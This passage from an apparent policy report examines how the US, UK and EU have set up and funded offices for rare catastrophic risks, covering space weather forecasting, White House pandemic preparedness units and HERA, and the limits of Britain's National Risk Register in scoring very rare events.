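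On 24 November Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced another bill to renew the act (*Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so they will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

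## Space weather: a national programme without mass casualties

Space weather means conditions on the Sun and in the space around the Earth that can disturb technology. As far as anyone knows, it has never killed large numbers of people, but the United States has a dedicated office for it, the Space Weather Prediction Center in Boulder, Colorado, which is part of NOAA's National Weather Service. The US government started forecasting space weather because radio operators wanted to know when their signals would fail, whereas the first pandemic programmes were funded out of fear of an attack.

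### From the Sun to a transformer

The Sun's activity rises and falls in a cycle of about eleven years. When it is high, tangled magnetic fields near the surface often snap into new shapes and release energy. Some of this energy leaves as a flare, a burst of radiation that reaches the Earth in about eight minutes. An eruption can also throw out a coronal mass ejection, a vast cloud of charged particles with its own magnetic field, which usually takes one to three days to arrive.

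If the cloud's magnetic field points the opposite way to the Earth's, the two fields connect and energy enters the Earth's field. Strong electric currents then flow high in the atmosphere and make the magnetic field at ground level fluctuate. The fluctuations produce an electric field, which drives current through any long conductor, such as a telegraph wire, a pipeline or a power line. For example, a field of 5 volts per kilometre along a 200 km power line adds up to 1,000 volts, which drives 200 amps through a circuit with a resistance of 5 ohms.

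That current changes slowly, over minutes, while the grid's normal current reverses direction 50 or 60 times a second. The slow current magnetises a transformer's iron core in one direction until it can't be magnetised any further. The transformer then heats up, distorts the normal current and makes it harder to keep the grid's voltage steady. Safety equipment may switch off parts of the grid, and the voltage can collapse. Places on old, hard rock are at greater risk because the ground conducts poorly, so more of the current flows through the power lines.

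Space weather also disrupts radio and satellites. X-rays from a flare thicken a layer of the upper atmosphere that absorbs short-wave radio, and storms distort GPS signals. Storms also heat the upper atmosphere, which expands and drags on satellites in low orbits. *Space Weather*, an overview for Congress by Lipiec and Humphreys (2022), reports that SpaceX lost at least 40 of 49 newly launched satellites this way in February 2022.

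Forecasters can see a cloud leave the Sun, but they can't tell which way its magnetic field points until it passes a spacecraft about 1.5 million km from Earth. By then it is usually 15 minutes to an hour away.

### How often to expect another 1859

Planners worry most about a repeat of the 1859 storm known as the Carrington event. During that storm, people saw auroras as far south as Cuba and El Salvador, and sparks started fires along telegraph lines, as Gibson (2018) told Congress.

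Scientists rate storms by how far they weaken the Earth's magnetic field near the equator. The standard index goes back to 1957, and the largest drop it records is 589 nanoteslas, in March 1989. Reconstructions of the 1859 storm range from about 850 to 1,760 nanoteslas. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from weaker storms to estimate how often one as strong as the 1859 storm happens.

The results depend heavily on the method of extrapolation. In 2012 the physicist Pete Riley assumed that storms become rarer only slowly as they get stronger, a pattern called a power law, and put the chance of another Carrington event at about 12% per decade. In 2017 Riley and Jeffrey Love, a USGS geophysicist, got 10.3% with a power law but 3.0% with a lognormal curve, which falls faster at the extreme. In 2019 David Moriña and colleagues modelled the waiting times between storms and got an even lower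 figure.

| Estimate | Chance in ten years | Chance in a four-year term |
|---|---|---|
| Riley | 12% | 5% |
| Riley and Love, power law | 10.3% | 4.3% |
| Riley and Love, lognormal | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Moriña and colleagues | 0.46–1.88% | 0.2–0.8% |

The estimates disagree less than they appear to, since the 95% confidence interval for Riley and Love's power law runs from 0.9% to 18.7%. They also depend on how the event is defined. Riley counted any storm above 850 nanoteslas, and a threshold of 1,760 would make the event much rarer. Even at the lowest estimate in the table, a Carrington event is far more likely than the impact of a 140-metre asteroid.

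### Forecasts for radio operators

The forecast centre is much older than these calculations. A history by Caldwell and colleagues, which Eos summarised in 2017, traces federal interest to the years between the world wars, when officials worried about interference with the long-distance radio that airlines and the armed forces depended on. By the 1930s government scientists were trying to warn radio users of solar disturbances.

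In 1942 bursts of radio noise from the Sun disrupted Britain's radar defences. The same year the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST, set up the Interservice Radio Propagation Laboratory to support military communications, using 44 observing stations around the world. In 1965 its peacetime successor gave rise to a Space Disturbance Laboratory, from which today's centre descends directly, according to Bonadonna, Lanzerotti and Stailey in *The National Space Weather Program*.

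During the Cold War, the armed forces and NASA also came to need space weather forecasts. The Air Force began setting up solar observatories in 1948. In May 1967 a solar storm interfered with radar and communications at northern defence sites, and the resulting alarm led the armed forces to expand their forecasting. NASA needed forecasts because astronauts on the way to the Moon would leave the protection of the Earth's magnetic field. One of the most intense radiation storms of the period came in August 1972, between two Apollo missions.

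Smaller storms interrupted these users' work every few years, so forecasts were useful to them immediately, even if they did not believe in a once-a-century catastrophe.

In 1982 NOAA's budget for space weather fell substantially, and the laboratory's staff asked the government's coordinating committee for a federal plan. The committee had not met for six years. It published a plan in 1983, but the government did not take up a later proposal for a national programme run from the White House.

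### Quebec and a programme of committees

On 13 March 1989 a geomagnetic storm brought down the power grid in Quebec within about 90 seconds. Around six million people lost electricity, most of them for about nine hours. The storm also wrecked a large transformer at a nuclear power station in New Jersey.

This was a focusing event by Birkland's definition, although it killed nobody. But the American response was slow and came mainly from scientists. In 1991 federal agencies that funded research, chiefly the NSF and NASA, began pressing for a joint programme. *The Critical Role of the Research Community in Space Weather Planning* credits the NSF with mobilising researchers to support it. Officials set up a working group in 1994 and published the first strategic plan of the National Space Weather Program in August 1995.

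Despite its name, the programme was a council of officials who had other jobs. The council eventually included ten agencies. It produced plans, encouraged the agencies to share computer models and helped get research to forecasters. It could not order an agency to spend money. By the definition used for other hazards, the dedicated office was still the forecast centre in Boulder.

### An attempt to close the centre

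The centre's users proved useful to it in 2003, when a Senate spending bill gave it no money for the following year. The centre cost about $7 million a year at the time. The bill's drafters suggested that the Air Force or NASA could do the forecasting instead.

The council sent an assessment of the centre's value to the White House science adviser, who passed the council's concerns to Congress. On 30 October a House subcommittee held a hearing. Witnesses included representatives of the Air Force's weather agency and NASA, the two organisations that were supposed to take over, and of the power, airline and communications industries. They explained why the centre had a distinct role, and Congress restored the money.

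The hearing happened to take place during one of the strongest series of solar storms in decades. Astronauts on the International Space Station took shelter, airlines rerouted polar flights, and part of Sweden lost power. The effect of the storms is hard to separate from that of the witnesses. Bonadonna and colleagues credit the council's lobbying, but Bonadonna had been its executive secretary.

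Few other offices for rare disasters could have called such witnesses. Airlines can use space weather forecasts to plan next week's flights, but they have no such use for asteroid forecasts. May's idea of a policy without a public therefore only partly fits space weather. Most voters have never heard of the centre, but its organised users would notice within days if it closed.

In 2005 NOAA decided to move the centre from its research arm to the National Weather Service, and the centre took its present name. The move put it in the same group as the National Hurricane Center and made forecasting its main job.

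### The trillion-dollar estimate

The catastrophe argument became prominent only after that. A 2006 review of the national programme recommended estimating the cost of the damage that space weather could do. A 2008 National Academies workshop report on the subject quoted an estimate that a severe storm could cost $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year, with recovery taking four to ten years.

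The figure depends on a storm destroying many large transformers at once. Manufacturers build these to order, and replacing one can take a year or more. If the grid switches itself off before its transformers overheat, as mostly happened in Quebec, engineers can restore power in hours or days. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets technical standards for the grid, concluded in 2012 that a voltage collapse was the most likely result of a severe storm. Experts still disagree about how many transformers would fail, and that number probably affects the cost more than the storm's exact strength does.

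The estimate still helped advocates present space weather as a possible national disaster rather than a technical nuisance. The insurance market Lloyd's published its own report in 2010. In 2011 John Holdren and the British government's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, wrote a joint newspaper article about solar storms. Bonadonna and colleagues write that the agencies in the programme encouraged articles like this one behind the scenes.

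On 23 July 2012, an extremely powerful solar eruption crossed the Earth's orbit at a point the planet had passed about a week earlier. The physicist Daniel Baker of the University of Colorado and colleagues published a study of it in December 2013. Baker thought that if it had hit the Earth, the world might still have been "picking up the pieces". The near miss was an unusual focusing event because almost nobody knew about it until scientists explained it.

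### Strategies, orders and a law

From 2010 the White House and Congress produced a steady run of policies:

| Step | Who pushed it | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| NASA authorisation act, 2010 | Congress's auditors, worried about ageing satellites | The White House science office must coordinate preparedness and review ten years of observing needs |
| Grid regulator's order, 2013 | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Power companies must adopt procedures for solar storms |
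| White House working group, 2014 | The science office | More than 20 agencies must write a joint strategy |
| National strategy and action plan, 2015 | The working group | Named agencies must complete about 100 tasks, within four months to five years |
| Executive order, 2016 | President Obama | Each department gets a defined role in forecasting, warning or recovery |
| Executive order, 2019 | President Trump | Agencies must plan for electromagnetic pulses, from solar storms or nuclear weapons |
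| PROSWIFT Act, 2020 | Members of Congress and scientific societies | Agencies must keep up observations and coordinate with one another |

The old programme had consisted mostly of scientists and forecasters. The main change in 2014 was that the new working group, known as SWORM, also included officials responsible for defence and homeland security. Emergency managers helped bring this about, according to the National Academies' *Planning the Future Space Weather Operations and Research Infrastructure* (2021). Most of their plans assumed a disaster in one region, which neighbouring states could help with, but a solar storm could hit much of the country at once. In 2019 FEMA listed only two natural hazards that could affect the whole nation, pandemics and space weather.

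The 2019 order brought in another group of advocates, who feared an enemy would explode a nuclear weapon high above the country. The last part of the resulting pulse affects power grids much as a solar storm does, so some of the same protection works against both. The order directed agencies to look for ways to make private companies invest in protection, whereas most federal policy on infrastructure relied on voluntary action.

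Congress began work on its own bill soon after the 2015 strategy. Ed Perlmutter, a Colorado Democrat and one of the main sponsors, told the House that Baker's testimony at a 2015 hearing had caught his attention (Schwarber 2020, *Space Weather Preparedness Bill Clears Congress*). Senator Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, was another main sponsor. Colorado is home to the forecast centre and Baker's university, so both sponsors had local reasons to care. A first attempt failed in 2018, when the two chambers advanced different bills. In 2020 a compromise passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote.

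The U.S. *PROSWIFT Act* mostly assigns responsibilities. NASA must keep an old solar observatory running as long as its data are good, and NOAA must arrange a backup. The NSF, the USGS and the Air Force must maintain instruments on the ground. The act also created a fifteen-person advisory group, with five members each from universities, space weather companies and the users of forecasts. At the request of Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, it let NOAA try buying data from private companies, which gave some of them a stake in the programme.

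President Trump signed the act but complained that it did nothing to protect the grid itself, which he wrote would leave the country vulnerable however good forecasts became. He was partly right. With a day's warning, grid operators can postpone maintenance and bring spare power stations into use, but forecasts do not strengthen transformers. The regulator's 2013 order had already addressed some of the grid's vulnerability. It needed no large appropriation, since power companies bear the cost and can usually pass it on to their customers.

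### Too little money for the policy

The act, like the 2016 order and the national strategies, gave agencies many duties and no new money. In *Findings and Recommendations to Successfully Implement PROSWIFT* (2023), the Space Weather Advisory Group put funding first among its eleven priorities and warned that the work would otherwise languish. The agencies did have existing budgets to draw on. In fiscal 2019 they spent nearly $350 million on space weather, of which NASA, which mostly does research, spent $264 million.

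The White House office in charge of coordination was also short of staff. It had a full-time space weather expert from 2014 to 2018, when most of the new policy appeared. The advisory group found that after 2018 the office gave the subject less than half of one person's time. Meanwhile, Congress made coordination the office's legal duty.

Forecasters relied on only six USGS magnetic observatories to estimate the electric fields that threaten the grid across the mainland United States. The gaps between the observatories exceeded 1,000 km and included Minnesota and New England, where the danger is high. The law gave the advisory group 180 days from its founding in April 2021 to survey forecast users, but the group did not release the results until September 2024, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Improving U.S. Space Weather Capabilities*.

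Tamara Dickinson, who led the White House's work on the 2015 strategy, argued in SpaceNews that the obstacle was money. "It is hard to imagine space weather needing more policy process", she wrote. Dickinson wrote much of the policy and so has an interest in calling it a success, but the advisory group reached a similar view of the funding. She also reported that the White House had since given the subject more priority.

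Strategies may have been easier to get than money because a strategy costs little and every agency can agree to it. Paying for a new network of instruments means taking money from something else, and the forecasts were already good enough for most users in most years.

### The storm of May 2024

The strongest geomagnetic storm in twenty years hit Earth in May 2024. People photographed auroras in places where they rarely appear, and some American farmers had to stop planting because the GPS guidance on their tractors became unreliable. The power grid kept working, which Dickinson credits to better forecasts and prompt action by companies.

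That is plausible, but the storm is weak evidence about a Carrington event. It reduced the magnetic field near the equator by about 400 nanoteslas, less than the 1989 storm did and at most half as much as the 1859 storm. Its mild effects could also mean that modern grids are sturdier than the trillion-dollar estimate assumed, so we cannot determine from one storm how much credit the forecasters deserve.

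The clearest trouble was in orbit, where the upper atmosphere swelled suddenly and satellites had difficulty holding their positions. There are now thousands more satellites in low orbits than in 2003, and operators need to know where they all are to avoid collisions. Moderate storms cause this problem too, which gives the forecast centre another set of users.

### A new monitor and the fight over its successors

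For years the centre relied on spacecraft that could have failed at any time. Its pictures of eruptions leaving the Sun came from SOHO, a research observatory that NASA and the European Space Agency launched in 1995. SOHO had exceeded its design life by 2016, when a U.S. Senate committee reported on an earlier space weather bill. NOAA's own solar wind monitor was launched in 2015, and its backup was a NASA craft launched in 1997.

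NOAA launched a replacement, SWFO-L1, in September 2025. It carries a camera for spotting eruptions and instruments to measure the solar wind before it reaches the Earth. Unlike SOHO, it mainly serves forecasters. NOAA planned two successors, for launch in 2029 and 2032, according to Defense-Aerospace's *NOAA budget cuts threaten DoD weather data and Indo-Pacific forecasting capabilities*.

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent NOAA its preliminary funding decisions for fiscal 2026. OMB's *2026 Passback Agency Funding Highlights* (2025) gave the successor satellites $150 million, almost the same as in 2024 but about $57 million less than NOAA had planned for. Because the programme was moving from design to construction, flat funding amounted to a cut.

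OMB also proposed moving the forecast centre to the Department of Homeland Security, because that department protects critical infrastructure. The proposal had some logic because the power grid is the main worry, but the centre also serves airlines, satellite operators and the armed forces, and it shares satellites and computers with the rest of NOAA. The move would have needed a new law. The House Science Committee's *Weathering the Solar Storm* (2026) still listed the head of the National Weather Service as a witness, along with NASA's director of solar research, for a hearing on space weather on 19 November 2026.

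Congress gave every main branch of NOAA more for fiscal 2026 than the administration had requested. For 2027, the administration asked for nearly $5.0 billion for NOAA's two largest accounts. The House committee's bill would provide nearly $6.5 billion, about 1% less than in 2026. These figures are from the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). Gerard (2026) writes in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* that the Senate's draft would hold NOAA's funding steady or raise it slightly.

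These totals cover everything from fisheries to hurricanes, so they are weak evidence about space weather in particular. They do suggest that the centre's move in 2005 from NOAA's research arm to the National Weather Service was lucky. The administration wanted to abolish the research arm, while the Weather Service was one of only two branches whose budgets it did not try to cut for 2027. Even so, NOAA as a whole had lost about a tenth of its staff since 2024.

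Research is more exposed to budget cuts. Balanced Weather's *White House releases FY27 budget* reports that the administration asked to cut NASA science funding, which pays for most federal research on space weather, by almost half, to $3.9 billion. Congress rejected similar cuts the year before.

### Britain starts from a list of risks

After the Icelandic ash cloud of 2010, the British government reviewed which other natural hazards it might have overlooked and identified severe space weather as one. It added severe space weather to its confidential national risk assessment in 2011 and to the public risk register, which ranks dangers by likelihood and impact, in 2012.

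Space weather also had advocates. James Arbuthnot, chairman of the House of Commons defence committee, told an international meeting on power grids in September 2010 that a devastating storm was certain to happen eventually. Bonadonna and colleagues think the article by Holdren and Beddington helped to establish the British service that planners were asking for the following year.

The business department then gave the Met Office, the national weather service, £4.6 million over three years to forecast space weather around the clock. The new centre opened in Exeter in October 2014. It was cheap partly because the Met Office already had forecasters on duty day and night, and could use American satellites and work with the centre in Boulder.

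British engineers were also less alarmed about the grid. In 2013 the Royal Academy of Engineering estimated that a Carrington event might damage about thirteen large transformers in Great Britain. Some areas could lose power, but the academy did not expect the whole grid to be out for years. The government still founded the centre, four years after a volcanic eruption. In the United States, the White House working group was set up 72 years after the wartime radio laboratory.

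## White House and European pandemic offices after Ebola and COVID-19

After 2018, the White House kept its legal duties on space weather but lost most of the staff time devoted to them. Its pandemic work has been even less stable. Since 1998, presidents and their advisers have repeatedly set up small units to coordinate the government's defences against disease, and their successors have often closed them, merged them or left them without staff.

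| Year | What the White House did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Created a health security post | Clinton's alarm about bioterrorism |
| 2001 | Dropped the post | A new president |
| 2002 | Set up a biodefence office | The anthrax letters |
| 2009 | Folded that office into a larger unit | A new president |
| By 2016 | Set up a health security directorate | Ebola in West Africa |
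| 2018 | Merged it with a unit for weapons | A new national security adviser |
| 2021 | Restored it | COVID-19 and a new president |
| 2023 | Opened a second office, as Congress required | COVID-19 |
| 2025 | Let both run out of staff | A new president |
| 2026 | Appointed one official to each | Ebola, measles and hantavirus outbreaks |

Most of the offices opened after an outbreak or an attack. Those that closed did so when new people took charge, and none closed after a finding that the danger had shrunk.

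All of these were coordinating offices. The money for vaccines and drugs stayed with programmes such as BARDA and the national stockpile.

### The Ebola directorate

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people. Only two of them died in the United States, but the epidemic caused panic there, and in October 2014 President Obama put Ron Klain, a lawyer and political adviser, in charge of the response for a few months. The White House later created a Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense within the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and security policy, so that the next president wouldn't have to improvise. Beth Cameron, a biologist, was the directorate's first head.

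President Trump kept the directorate at first, under Tim Ziemer, a retired admiral who had run the government's malaria programme. In May 2018 John Bolton, the new national security adviser, reorganised the council's staff. Ziemer left, and Bolton merged the directorate with the staff who worked on weapons of mass destruction.

### Whether the merger hurt the COVID-19 response

In March 2020 Cameron argued in *The Washington Post* that the country had lost valuable time because the closure left no unit in the White House responsible for spotting an outbreak early and making the agencies act. According to TIME, other health experts blamed the closure for the government's erratic response in the first months.

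The testing failure fits this argument best. In February 2020 the CDC sent out faulty test kits, while the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, kept most other laboratories from using their own. Neither agency could fix this alone, so a coordinating office might have helped.

Tim Morrison, who led the merged directorate in 2018 and 2019, replied in the same newspaper that the White House had not dissolved its pandemic office. He wrote that the council's staff had become bloated under Obama, and that specialists in natural outbreaks and in biological weapons worked on overlapping problems and did better in one team. The White House had published a national biodefence strategy four months after the merger.

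Some evidence supports Morrison's side. *The New York Times* reported in April 2020 that the merged office had received intelligence in early January predicting that the virus would reach the United States. Within weeks its staff were raising options such as keeping people home from work, but Trump did not ask the public to stay home until mid-March. It isn't obvious that a separate directorate would have persuaded him to act on the warning.

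Formal preparedness also predicted performance poorly. In October 2019, well after the merger, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first of 195 countries. Cameron was by then working for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organisations that produced the index.

The merger probably did some harm, most plausibly by delaying a fix for the testing problem. It is unlikely to have caused most of what went wrong, and nobody has found a good way to measure how much it contributed.

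### A law to keep the office open

President Biden restored the directorate on his first day in office in January 2021, and Cameron returned to run it. But a later president could remove it just as easily. So Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington State, and Richard Burr, the Republican behind the 2006 preparedness act, wrote a bill to establish a pandemic office by law. Congress passed it in December 2022 as the PREVENT Pandemics Act, part of a larger spending law.

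The act requires the White House to have an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, led by a presidential appointee. The office opened in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force general. The Security Council's directorate remained and handled threats abroad, while the new office concentrated on domestic ones.

The office had no budget of its own. Its staff were on loan from other agencies, which kept paying their salaries, according to Goodman's 2025 CNN report, *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness*. Friedrichs estimated that doing everything the law required would cost about $6.8 million a year, less than 1% of BARDA's budget. Congress later added some money to the general White House budget but never set any aside for the office. Friedrichs blamed the stopgap spending laws of those years,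 but they can't be the whole reason, because Congress passed full-year spending bills in March 2024. TIME put the office's actual running costs in 2024 at about $2 million, which probably excludes many of the borrowed salaries.

In March 2024 officials found the H5N1 bird flu virus in American dairy cattle. Friedrichs brought together the CDC, the FDA, the agriculture department and others, daily at first and weekly by the end of Biden's term. The office helped arrange milk testing, payments to farmers and a contract with Moderna for a vaccine in case the virus began to spread between people. Its staff also wrote a playbook for responding to biological emergencies.

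Accounts of the office's peak size differ, but it was probably between 18 and the low twenties of people. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, from July 2026, gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024. Goodman reported about 20, and a former co-leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health, an online magazine, that it had more than 20 experts. TIME counted 18 in January 2025, including 14 career officials on temporary assignment. TIME's count is the most useful because it was made at the time and includes a partial breakdown. It suggests that 15 is too low for the peak, unless NOTUS left out some of the officials on temporary assignment.

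### How the office emptied

Trump had told TIME in April 2024 that he would probably disband the office, which he called a "way of giving out pork". He argued that the country had learned a lot from COVID-19 and could mobilise when it needed to. The government's quick mobilisation to buy vaccines in 2020 gives this argument some support, but it relied partly on BARDA, which already existed and had spent years working with drug companies.

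A president can't abolish an office that Congress has established by law, Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, told Goodman. But the president decides whom to appoint. Friedrichs and his deputy were political appointees, so they left when Biden did, and the borrowed officials began returning to the agencies that paid them. To keep the office going, the new administration would have had to choose a director and ask those agencies for more people, but it did neither.

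The office had six staff left when Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. A few weeks later, Goodman reported that only one would remain by the end of the week and that the White House had removed the office's pages from its website. By the end of June, it had no staff. Trump had signed an order on his first day back giving the office's director a seat on the National Security Council, but the office had no director.

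This is an example of hollowing out, which means keeping an office on paper while removing its staff, leader or funding. The 2022 law had blocked the method Bolton used in 2018, but it couldn't make a president fill the jobs.

### Gerald Parker's job

Sources disagree about whether the office had a leader in early 2025 because they differ on what Gerald Parker's job was. Parker, a veterinarian who had long worked on biodefence in government, joined the White House in the first weeks of the new administration. Several news outlets reported that he would direct the pandemic office, and NOTUS still described him that way in 2026. The former co-leader wrote in Think Global Health that Parker was never appointed to that post and led only the Security Council's biosecurity unit.

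The evidence favours the former co-leader's account. Goodman gives Parker's title as senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, which is a Security Council title, and the White House never formally announced an appointment to the other office. The confusion is understandable because the White House would not tell Goodman what Parker's role was, and Murray complained that Trump had in effect moved the pandemic office into the council. Parker probably did some of the work of both offices. His resignation in July 2025 left both empty.

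Raj Panjabi, who had run the Security Council's directorate under Biden, saw advantages in a single unit. He told Goodman that the council was better at getting decisions through the government and that it was good to have one person in one office. Murray objected that Congress had wanted a separate office that would answer to Congress. The public can also request the pandemic office's records, whereas the Security Council's are legally protected from disclosure.

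Panjabi's argument depended on somebody holding the job. For most of the following year nobody did.

### One official in July 2026

In early July 2026 the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a physician and former FDA official, to lead the pandemic office. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola epidemic, returned to the National Security Council as director of bioresponse. By then the country had been through a record measles outbreak and a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, and an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was on course to become the largest ever recorded.

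A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness, working closely with the agencies. Brenner was on loan from the health department to help with the outbreaks. Sharing the job among three councils could work if each has people who know the subject. But all three have many other responsibilities, and the 2022 law was meant to give the job to a single office dedicated to it.

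Former officials praised both appointees, particularly Idowu, but thought two people were far too few. One told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". Several of these critics had worked for Biden or for the office itself, so their view is unsurprising, but they had a concrete example of stalled work. In May 2025 Trump ordered new rules for research that could make viruses more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. More than a year later the White House science office had not published them, and a former official blamed turnover among the people responsible.

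It is harder to show that the empty office made any outbreak worse. The CDC and other agencies kept working, and bird flu meetings continued about twice a month in early 2025. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group critical of the administration, asked the office and the health department in July for records of their plans and meetings. The group wanted to know whether officials had replaced the Biden-era playbook, which departing staff had handed to the Security Council.

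The office may already be losing its only known official. On 10 November 2026, *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a list kept by the health policy research group KFF, still named Brenner as director. On 30 November, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chose her as acting head of the FDA. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) describes the change as immediate, while Bettelheim (2026), in *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief*, wrote that she would succeed an acting commissioner who was leaving soon. Neither article reported whether anyone would replace her at the pandemic office. Running the FDA is a full-time job, so she is unlikely to have much time for the office if she keeps both posts.

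Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Murray is the senior Democrat on its appropriations committee. She will be in a better position to get the office a budget, but the president will still choose its director.

### Why so few people defended it

The pandemic office arranged help for many people who had little reason to know it existed. Friedrichs told Goodman that the office spent $2.8 billion on payments to dairy farmers, milk testing and other work. Since the office had no budget, other departments must have supplied the money. A farmer who received a payment would thank the agriculture department, and a vaccine company would maintain its relationship with the health department, which signs the contracts. Friedrichs said the office had worked "very much behind the scenes". This may have helped it get agencies to cooperate, but it also meant that the objections in 2025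 came mostly from former officials, health experts and a few members of Congress.

When a Senate bill threatened the space weather centre in 2003, airlines and power companies could explain what they would lose. But a coordinating office mainly serves other government agencies, which can't easily lobby against the president, and some of them may not mind losing the office.

The lack of outside supporters is probably not the full explanation. KFF also lists the White House's Office of National AIDS Policy as vacant, even though people with HIV have some of the best-organised patient groups in the country. Small White House offices seem vulnerable even when a disease has vocal advocates, because a president can leave them empty without cancelling anyone's treatment or grant.

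### Europe's authority with a budget

The European Union responded to COVID-19 by founding an office that could make purchases. In September 2020, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a European equivalent of BARDA. A year later the Commission set up the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), with a planned budget of €6 billion for 2022 to 2027. That is about €1 billion a year, well over a hundred times what Friedrichs thought the American office needed.

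During the 2022 mpox outbreak, HERA bought more than 300,000 vaccine doses for member states, the first time the EU had bought vaccines directly from its own budget. In 2023 it agreed to pay several manufacturers up to €160 million a year to keep factories ready to produce 325 million doses a year in an emergency. In 2024 it arranged for 15 countries to buy up to 665,000 doses of a bird flu vaccine, with an option on 40 million more. These contracts gave companies and national health ministries a direct interest in HERA, as BioShield's contracts had done for American suppliers.

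HERA has had setbacks too. In February 2024 EU leaders cut €1 billion from the health programme that provides much of its money, mainly to fund aid to Ukraine and other priorities. In July 2025 the Commission proposed ending that programme as a separate fund from 2028 and moving health spending into a much larger competitiveness fund, where it would compete with industrial projects. But HERA was still awarding contracts years after the pandemic, and because the EU budgets for seven years at a time, its funding is somewhat less uncertain from year to year than that of American programmes.

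HERA has a weaker legal basis than the American office, which has its own founding law. The Commission created HERA by its own decision, as one of its departments. Members of the European Parliament complained that this left them with little say over it, and the Commission could reorganise it without a new law. But HERA had money, which the American office did not, and it has done much better.

The comparison is imperfect because HERA is an operating programme, and its closest American counterpart is BARDA, which also survived. HERA has also never come under a new leader opposed to it. Von der Leyen, who proposed it, won a second term in 2024 and still leads the Commission, whereas the American office lost its staff as soon as the presidency changed hands.

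## Attempts to cover all catastrophic risks at once

When governments set up a separate office for each danger, a danger that nobody has championed is left without one. A government can try to close such gaps with a single process that ranks every serious risk and makes someone responsible for each. Britain has done this since the early 2000s. Officials compile a classified National Security Risk Assessment, and since 2008 the government has also published a less detailed version, the National Risk Register.

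### How the register scores a risk

Each department identifies risks in its own field and writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, meaning the worst plausible version, excluding very unlikely extremes. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the scenarios. Officials then score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact and place it on a grid. A lead department is responsible for preparing for each risk.

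The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the current likelihood bands. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2–1%, 3 means 1–5%, 4 means 5–25% and 5 means more than 25%. These are chances over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for attacks, because attackers' plans change faster. Impact runs from minor to catastrophic, based on the worst effects across seven areas such as human welfare and the economy.

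This works well enough for comparing floods with power cuts. It works badly for very rare events, as the next table shows by applying the bands to Cassidy and Mani's eruption rates and Holdren's asteroid rates. (These are not official scores.)

| Event | Chance in a year | Chance in five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 7 eruption anywhere | 0.16% | 0.8% | 2 |
| Magnitude 8 eruption anywhere | 0.007% | 0.035% | 1 |
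| Impact of a 140-metre asteroid | 0.003% | 0.017% | 1 |
| Impact of a 1 km asteroid | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 1 |

A magnitude 8 eruption is about 70 times as likely as the impact of a 1 km asteroid, but both score 1 for likelihood. The impact scale is also capped, so a disaster that kills tens of thousands of people could score the same as one that kills a billion. A reader of the grid could not tell which of these very rare events deserved more money.

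Until a few years ago, officials considered only the next two years for every risk. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told a House of Lords inquiry, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Roger Hargreaves, whose secretariat compiled the assessment, had defended the short period earlier in the inquiry, arguing that longer forecasts are more uncertain. Both had a point, but a longer period doesn't change the order of the rare risks. The chance of a magnitude 7 eruption rises from 0.3% over two years to 2.4% over fifteen, and the chances of the other rare events grow by about the same factor.

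### The ash cloud that nobody had listed

In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent ash across Europe, and authorities closed about 300 airports for most of a week. The closures affected 7 million passengers and cost airlines $1.7 billion. The new edition of the government's register, published the month before, did not mention volcanoes.

Icelandic volcanoes erupt often, so the eruption was foreseeable. But John Beddington, the chief scientific adviser at the time, said that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland". The process relied on departments to notice risks in their own fields, and no department had much reason to think about foreign volcanoes.

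After the eruption, the government looked for other hazards it had missed, which led to Britain's space weather centre. Listing risks together helped because one surprise led officials to another danger that had not yet struck. But ten years later, the register's volcano entry still dealt mainly with eruptions in Iceland, according to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021).

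### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Officials had ranked pandemic influenza among the country's most serious risks since 2010. In the 2017 register, they gave influenza and new infectious diseases the same likelihood score, 4 out of 5. But they thought an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, while a new disease, such as a novel coronavirus, could kill up to 100.

By January 2023 COVID-19 had killed some 211,000 people in Britain. James Arbuthnot, who had warned about solar storms in 2010 and later chaired the Lords inquiry, gave this figure in a debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that tracks Parliament. Before the pandemic, officials used a five-point impact scale on which each extra point meant ten times as much harm, so an underestimate by a factor of about 2,000 is an error of more than three points.

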